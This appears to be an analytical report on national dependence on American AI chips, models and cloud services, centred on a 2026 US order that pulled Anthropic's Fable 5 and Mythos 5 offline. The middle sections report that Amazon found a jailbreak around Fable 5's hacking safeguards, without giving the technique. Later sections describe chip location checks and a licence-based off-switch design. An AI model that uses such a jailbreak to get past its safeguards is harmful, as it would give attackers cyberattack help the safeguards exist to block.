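China is the only other country with its own version of every layer. Huawei designs AI chips, the software to program them and the networks to connect them, and it has built a datacentre that uses these chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI puts that site's computing power at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's.

Chinese AI chips have relied partly on foreign components. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. American export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

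Memory is now the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production can be divided by where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | China, using a slower type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign, smuggled |

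About a third of the 1.5 million chips would therefore contain foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-speed memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's until 2028. China is becoming more independent, but this leaves it with much less computing power than it could buy on an open market.

China also still uses many American chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

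China depends less on the United States for its models than for its chips. Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI hold their own models' weights, so nobody in the United States can withdraw them. But Chinese developers have trained many of these models on NVIDIA chips, and several have drawn on American models through distillation. If China were cut off from American technology, it could keep running its existing models but would find the next generation much harder to train.

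## Can the United States switch off another country's AI?

Within hours, the United States can cut another country off from models that run on American companies' computers. In June 2026 an American order to one company took two leading models offline worldwide. Chips that a country owns and runs itself are much harder to stop, because nobody has publicly shown that today's AI chips contain a remote off-switch.

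### Five ways to lose access

| What ends | Washington's legal power | Who must act | When users would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | An export control order, though lawyers dispute this use | The AI developer | Minutes after the developer acts |
| A cloud account | Sanctions | The cloud company | Minutes to hours after the company acts |
| Use of installed chips | No law made for the purpose | The chipmaker, through a switch that isn't known to exist | Days, under one proposed design |
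| Software updates and repairs | Export controls on software, parts and technical help | Makers of chips, servers and software | Weeks to years |
| Deliveries of new chips | Export controls | Makers of chips and servers | Months to years |

The first two timings come from real cases, while the others are estimates.

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so either can cut off access by refusing requests. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the US government decides.

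The US government usually has to act through a company. Its fastest tool for models and chips is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

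A ban on exporting new chips to a country does not stop the chips it already has from working. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Chinese customers lost future deliveries but kept the chips they had. The harm comes later, as other countries move ahead. The record size for a single AI datacentre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a country that matched the record today and then received no more chips would, after two and a half years, have a site one-eighth the size of the largest.

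Losing updates and repairs also does harm gradually. When Commerce restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, a temporary licence let American companies keep supporting its existing phones until August 2020, though new models could not include Google's apps. If 5 per cent of a datacentre's working chips failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 86 per cent would still work after three years without replacements. Capacity might fall faster, because one failed network switch can put many working chips out of use. Missing security updates could cause harm sooner still, because attackers quickly exploit newly published flaws.

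### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Two days later Amazon told government officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

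US officials called Anthropic at 1 pm Washington time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The source said the officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, nine hours after the call.

In the letter, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered most foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but exempted permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore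 cut off everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the recalled model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's other models stayed online, so most customers could switch to an older one.

Some companies first had to find out where they were using Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have built Fable 5 into internal tools and automated systems, some of which switch to the newest model by themselves.

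### Was the danger real?

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence services could use. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, and that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. If these tests are right, foreigners blocked from Fable 5 could still get from other models anything dangerous that this jailbreak would have given them.

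Anthropic ran the tests itself, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading. But an American official said the government had run its own tests, and two agencies rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. The government hasn't published those tests, so the public evidence favours Anthropic.

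Officials may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a report that they suspected such access, though the evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject with it.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls clearly apply to a chip that leaves the country. But when someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, they receive only an answer, and the model's weights stay on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Companies had relied on those opinions since.

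The Commerce Department could argue that a model's answers give away its technology, because a rival can use them to train a copy through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can similarly recover source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude finished programs.

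Rozenshtein considers the order at least plausible, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The vote suggests many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to control such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over Commerce's order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

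These doubts gave foreign users very little protection. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, because a company that faces criminal penalties can't safely wait for a judge to rule. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners without an order, because the government asked it to.

### How access came back

Foreign governments had to ask the US government for access. Britain requested an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU held talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

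The Next Web also lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations that lost access to Mythos 5. That is probably wrong, because the same article describes ENISA as still negotiating for access days before the order. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the agency got the model only in September.

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day.

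In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on rules for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power to test them. These published terms give foreign customers no notice or protection if Washington acts again.

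### A kill switch aimed at allies?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their technology. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected similar reactions from Finland, Germany and Britain. One came from Al Carns, a British member of parliament, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

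Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects this reading in *The Anthropic episode*. He argues that the government wanted the models offline for everyone, and points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, for Americans too. When Anthropic refused, officials needed a law they could use at once, and export control was the best available. That law governs what foreigners receive, so the order had to be about foreigners.

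Christakis also considers other laws the government might have used. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, which would be hard to claim when an American company serves American users. The Defense Production Act lets the government have its orders filled first at a factory but is poorly suited to recalling a product. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a medicine.

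Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) supports his account of the motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising it would force the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

But the way access returned fits Christakis's argument less well. When officials began to make exceptions, they chose American organisations and gave Britain nothing. On 3 July Axios reported that it was still unclear when Anthropic's models would reach allied countries. Washington may not have intended to punish its allies, but it gave Americans priority over them.

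Christakis had criticised the use of nationality as a security test, since the order shut out a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He accepts that the dependence is real and that one government's decision took the models away from everyone.

For a country that relies on American models, the motive in June matters less than what Washington could do next time. A cut-off aimed at one country might be easier to carry out than the one in June. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, but it already bars access from within China and could do the same for another country without cutting off any Americans. The limits that Christakis finds in emergency economic powers would also offer less protection, since a foreign government is abroad.

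### The prosecutor's email account

The US government has a firmer legal basis for closing cloud accounts, because sanctions can bar American companies from serving a named person or organisation. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard Law Review.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

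Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official under sanctions. Both sides therefore agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account and that the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear who made the final decision and who carried it out.

The distinction matters a great deal to Microsoft, which doesn't want other governments to think it would shut down a public institution on Washington's orders. Khan couldn't use his email either way. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

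A whole company can lose its service as well. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. The sanctions on Nayara came from the EU, so decisions by governments other than the United States can also lead an American cloud provider to cut off a customer.

These cases involved one official and one company. To cut off an entire country's cloud services, a president would have to declare an emergency and impose sanctions on that country's government or economy, as the United States has done to its adversaries. No president has done that to a close ally. But the law allows this, and a country whose ministries and AI datacentres all rely on one American cloud company would have very little time to react.

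### China's accusation about the H20

A country that owns its chips is safer, unless someone can disable them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. In August a social media account linked to Chinese state television said the H20 could be shut down through a hardware backdoor.

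NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and its security chief argued that adding one would create a weakness for hackers to exploit.

Neither side was neutral, since China wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there. But China, which made the accusation and had plenty of H20s to take apart, published no technical evidence. So the H20 probably has no such switch, although nobody can rule out a hidden circuit among billions of others.

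A special circuit might not be necessary. NVIDIA writes the software that its chips need, so in principle it could send out an update that disables them. The owner would have to install it, and a careful owner could test each update on a few machines first. If an American company operates the site, it could stop the service itself.

### Location checks

The US government's current plans for chips focus on locating them, mainly to stop smuggling to China. The Commerce bureau that enforces export controls has very few staff for this, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are.

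Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft for checking where chips are: inspecting the site, having the company vouch for their location, or having the chips answer signals. For the signal method, a trusted server can send a request that only a particular chip can answer, and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

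The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who once designed chips, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm this.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Foster's account and the prototypes suggest the technology is feasible, but don't show that it would work reliably on millions of chips.

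On 9 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law but hadn't passed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House had included it in the final version of the annual defence bill. That version also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.

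Tracking a chip's location doesn't stop it from working. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act did not require kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, to a later study.

Some lawmakers have wanted to go further. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence.

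| Feature | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own tracking software | Exists, and customers choose whether to use it | No |
| Location checks by timed signals | Working prototypes, according to supporters | No |
| Compulsory location checks | In a bill before Congress | No, judging by an earlier draft |
| Chips that won't start without a licence | Proposed by a congressman in 2025 | Yes |
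| Off-switches throughout the chip | Research design | Yes |

### How a built-in off-switch would work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed public design for an off-switch built into AI chips. Each chip stops working unless it regularly receives permission to continue. A shutdown signal would be unreliable, because the owner of a smuggled chip could disconnect it from the internet.

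Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Whenever the chip is switched on, each block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job the chip needs, such as routing data.

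The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. The large number of blocks makes tampering difficult, because a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks would take up very little room on the chip. Petrie estimates that each would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

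If each licence lasted a few days, Washington could stop an ally's datacentre within days by declining to issue the next one. It wouldn't need to send anything to the site, so an air gap would give no protection. But this depends on who holds the signing key, which Petrie leaves open, suggesting that several parties could share control. A buyer that could sign licences for its own chips would be safe from an American refusal. If every licence needed both countries' signatures, either country could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

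The switch would also give attackers a new target. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would disable all the chips that relied on it. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies in different places and issuing licences that last long enough for engineers to repair a broken connection.

None of this affects the chips that countries own today. New hardware takes years to design, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. Petrie has also proposed a version that uses the security features of existing chips. This version could arrive sooner, but a skilled attacker with physical access might find it easier to defeat.

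### What would it cost Washington to cut off an ally?

The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American chips, cloud services and models as a package. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, thinks the June order badly damaged that plan. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes didn't apply to them, and foreigners concluded that it did apply to everyone else. European customers began to look for other suppliers, and Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States.

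The Snowden affair raised fears about who could read foreigners' data, while the June order was about whether they could use a service at all. A customer might accept some risk of spying but still refuse to build a hospital system on a model that could be cut off in an afternoon. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the order's message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI".

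American AI developers would probably lose business before NVIDIA did, because models are far easier to replace than NVIDIA's chips. The prospect of another order also makes AI companies riskier for investors, as Bove pointed out in July, when Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Cutting off allied countries also weakens security. Their banks, hospitals and utilities can use a model like Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, said the June order hurt these defenders, helped Chinese competitors gain ground and angered Europeans. Many of these banks, hospitals and utilities use the same software as American ones, so a flaw that a French engineer missed without the model could later let an attacker into an American network.

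The amount of business American companies lost in June is unknown. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and many governments were already paying for their own AI projects. Kerry counts about 135 such projects in 46 countries, but most of them can't have been a response to the order. The European Commission had proposed its own law on cloud computing and AI nine days before the order. A long cut-off aimed at a single ally would probably do far more commercial damage than the brief one that hit everyone.

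Washington also needs its allies' help. It has brought 24 governments into Pax Silica, an agreement to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, and members would have good reason to doubt the agreement's value if the United States cut off one of them. Some allies could retaliate. The Netherlands could delay exports of ASML's machines or the repairs they need, which would slow the production of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. The Dutch would be reluctant to do this, because it would hurt ASML and every country waiting for chips, including their own.

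## Does American technology make a datacentre more or less secure?

Even a government that trusts the United States never to cut off its access to American technology has to protect its systems from other attackers. If its main worry is hacking by China or Russia, a large American cloud company will probably protect it better than a small domestic provider. But one mistake by the American company can expose thousands of customers at once, and American law can compel it to hand over their data.

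### What a very large supplier can do

In 2021 Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years, and in 2024 it said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security reforms. Few governments could match that, let alone a local hosting company. These are Microsoft's own figures, though, and they don't measure how much its security has improved.

A cloud company can also repair a flaw for all its customers at once by fixing its own servers, and most customers never need to know. A ministry that runs its own machines has to hear about the flaw, test the fix and install it, perhaps while attackers are already using the flaw elsewhere.

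The largest suppliers see attacks on many customers, so what they learn from an attack on a bank in one country can help them protect a hospital in another. For example, hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft detected a new program built to wipe Ukrainian computers. It warned the government and, by its own account, updated its antivirus software within three hours. Ukraine had also just changed its law to let ministries keep data in clouds abroad. Microsoft says that an early Russian missile strike hit a government datacentre, but that ministries kept working because they had moved so much to the cloud.

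That is close to the situation this section is about, because a third state attacked a non-American government and American suppliers helped that government cope. Most of the details come from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest because it sells cloud services.

Quick repairs may soon matter more. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

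Allies can also benefit from American intelligence, which helped to expose the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. But the United States can withdraw it. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, in the middle of a war, to pressure the Ukrainian government.

### Who heard about the encryption flaws first?

In 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist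 future quantum computers.

| Who | How they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own tests | "In recent months" |
| US government | From the companies | Promptly afterwards |
| Britain's cyber agency | From its American partner, in secret | By 3 December, exact date unknown |
| EU officials | Early press reports, according to Politico | Late November |
| Most datacentre operators | A public statement by US agencies | 2 December |

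The public statement, from the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, named no company (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. His agency had learned of it through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

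EU officials had much less information. Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised Politico's report, describes them trying to assess the risk and reassure the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Belgian university KU Leuven, expected Europe to keep getting the most important information late.

Germany's position is harder to judge. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reports that on 30 November the country's cyber agency was examining a rumour, spread by Elon Musk among others, that an AI company had broken the widely used RSA-2048 encryption standard. An agency that knew nothing would have examined the rumour, but one that had been secretly briefed and couldn't admit it might have done the same.

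The disclosure is good evidence that a close alliance with the United States is valuable. Britain could tell its public that the threat was real while others were still guessing. But that was probably because of an intelligence partnership dating from the 1940s, not because Britain buys American chips and cloud services. EU countries also buy a great deal of American technology, but as far as is publicly known, this did not get EU officials an early briefing. A government shouldn't count American intelligence as a benefit of choosing an American supplier unless the contract or a treaty promises it.

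Those who learned of the threat last could still adopt post-quantum encryption, because the standards are public. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that, after the American warning, the European Commission said it shared the concerns and German authorities did not rule out bringing their deadlines forward. Large suppliers do much of the work of switching for their customers. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything.

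Latecomers lack the information they need to set priorities. An operator with thousands of encrypted connections can't tell which to replace first if nobody will name the weak algorithms. Delay also puts health records at risk, because a state can copy encrypted traffic today and read it years later if it learns how to break the encryption.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. It could use a weakness for spying until other countries fix it. There is no public evidence that it did so here, and secrecy also keeps the weakness from criminals and China. In July Anthropic published attacks on two other algorithms, one of them a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Those attacks affected no systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so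 publishing them was much safer.

The NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime", according to an Axios report cited in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). If so, the agency will usually hear about the most dangerous future discoveries before any foreign government does.

### One stolen key, 22 organisations

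The most damaging evidence against American suppliers comes from an American government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that in May and June 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. Some of the victims were in Britain, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

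When a person logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a small file that proves who they are. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server accepts any token with a valid signature. The hackers had one of these signing keys, so they could make their own tokens and did not need anyone's password.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A second flaw made Microsoft's servers accept it for business and government accounts too, which gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox on its Exchange Online service, anywhere in the world.

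The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid for a premium licence that recorded who opened which mailbox, and it had written its own alarm to check those records. A foreign ministry on a cheaper licence would not have had those records.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It published a mistaken explanation in September 2023, admitted the mistake to the board that November, and didn't correct it publicly until March 2024.

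Robert Joyce, a member of the board, saw a significant effort at Microsoft to improve (Joyce 2024, in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But he wrote this only a month after Microsoft's correction, and shortly after the separate Russian break-in that began with a guessed password. The board can't check on Microsoft's progress because the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

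The board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The theft is therefore a good reason to compare suppliers carefully, but a much weaker reason to avoid American ones altogether. A domestic provider that protected its signing keys badly would be just as exposed, although fewer customers would be at risk.

Suppose 100 ministries share one large cloud that has a 1 per cent chance each year of a breach exposing all of them. On average, one ministry a year would be exposed. If each ministry instead used its own small provider with a 5 per cent chance of a breach, the average would be five a year, but only the shared cloud could realistically expose all 100 in the same week. Both percentages are invented, and a real attacker would put more effort into the shared cloud because it holds so much data. A single ministry may still be better off there, but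 an alliance whose members all choose the same cloud takes on a risk of simultaneous exposure that no member would notice by assessing only its own security.

### Updates and chips that buyers can't check

A supplier that can repair every customer's software overnight can also break it, or pass on an attacker's code, just as quickly. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages networks. Around 18,000 customers received the update, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The signature proved who had issued the update, but not that its code was safe.

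Waiting two weeks to install an update gives others time to find a problem with it, but leaves the customer exposed in the meantime to every flaw the update was meant to fix. The wait would not have helped with SolarWinds, whose tainted updates went unnoticed for months.

Inspection helps only a little. Microsoft lets some governments read its source code, but they must confirm that the program on their machines was built from that code, and do so again for each new version. NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its driver since 2022, but the chip's design and the firmware that runs on it remain closed. As with Chinese-made parts, a buyer can't rule out a hidden function that ordinary tests would miss.

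This is a fair objection to American technology, but it is seldom a reason to choose an alternative. A small domestic provider that runs large AI models will normally also buy NVIDIA's chips and have to install NVIDIA's updates with fewer people to test them. A country would need its own chips, firmware and factories to escape the problem, and even then its government would have to trust the people who made them.

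### What does the CLOUD Act allow?

American authorities can also get data from a supplier by legal order. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give prosecutors emails that it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court. Congress settled it in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored.

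The Act covers companies under American jurisdiction, whatever their customers' nationality. These can include a European provider with enough business in the United States. Storing data in Paris or Kuala Lumpur doesn't protect it if the provider's American parent company can retrieve it.

Under the Act, prosecutors normally need a warrant to read the contents of someone's files, and a judge must find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. The provider can challenge the order in court. It has a specific right to do so if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the order would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. In other cases it must rely on more general legal arguments. The Act also doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data.

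These safeguards depend heavily on the provider, because a court can forbid it from telling the customer about the order. A health ministry might therefore have to rely on an American company to defend the ministry's interests in an American court, in a case the ministry doesn't know about.

Some European fears concern a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A court approves the general procedures but not the individual targets. For a foreign government's own correspondence, this surveillance is probably a greater worry than a criminal warrant.

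In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act. EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* reports that their talking points included Justice Department oversight of requests and the companies' right to go to court. Diplomats were also told to stress that Chinese law makes companies hand over data with no effective right of appeal. The comparison with China is fair, but it only helps a government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, not one choosing between American and domestic suppliers. Rubio also had a commercial motive, as he complained that foreign governments were citing the Act to exclude American companies from contracts.

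On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes testimony that Microsoft provides data if the law compels it to.

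Carniaux was describing a law that had been public for seven years, and any American cloud company would have had to give the same answer, although critics treated his as a confession. His testimony shows that Microsoft can't promise to refuse, but it isn't evidence that American officials have taken French health records.

American access to foreign data is mostly a separate problem from Chinese or Russian hacking, but the two can overlap. Any copy that American agencies hold gives a third state another place to steal the data from, and Salt Typhoon has already reached American wiretap systems.

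### Why customer-held keys help less with AI

A customer can reduce both risks by keeping its encryption keys away from the cloud company. How much this helps depends on when the company can use the keys.

| Arrangement | What the cloud company can read | Can a model use the data? |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds the keys | Everything | Yes |
| The customer holds the keys and releases them for each use | Data in use at that moment | Yes |
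| The customer never releases the keys | Nothing | No |

The third arrangement works very well for backups. An American court could order the company to hand over the files, and a hacker could steal them, but neither could read them without the customer's key.

A model can't summarise a file that it can't read, so an AI service needs one of the other two. Suppose a ministry has 10 million encrypted patient records, and its AI service opens 20,000 of them a day. Someone with access to the running service for a day could copy 0.2 per cent of the archive. With access for a year, they could copy 73 per cent of it if the service never opened the same record twice.

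Customer-held keys that the service can use would not have stopped the 2023 hackers either. The hackers' forged tokens made them look like the mailbox owners, so the mail system would have fetched the key and decrypted the messages for them.

Confidential computing can stop the cloud company's staff from looking at a customer's data. The customer releases the key to its data only to hardware that proves it is running approved software, but then has to trust the chipmaker's proof. A simpler precaution is to delete questions and answers as soon as the user has finished with them, so that a later order for stored data can't obtain them.

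### Three ways to host a health ministry's AI service

Suppose a health ministry outside the United States wants an AI service that summarises patient records for hospital doctors. It has chosen an open-weight model that will run on NVIDIA chips inside the country, and now only has to choose who will host it.

An American cloud company could run the service in its local datacentres. A domestic firm could run it on the American company's cloud software, as S3NS, a Thales company, does with Google's. Or a small domestic provider could run it on its own servers. The scores below rate risk from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). They are rough judgements, because nobody publishes comparable breach rates.

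| Host | Attack by a third state | American access | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| American cloud run by a local firm | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Small domestic provider | 4 | 1 | 4 |

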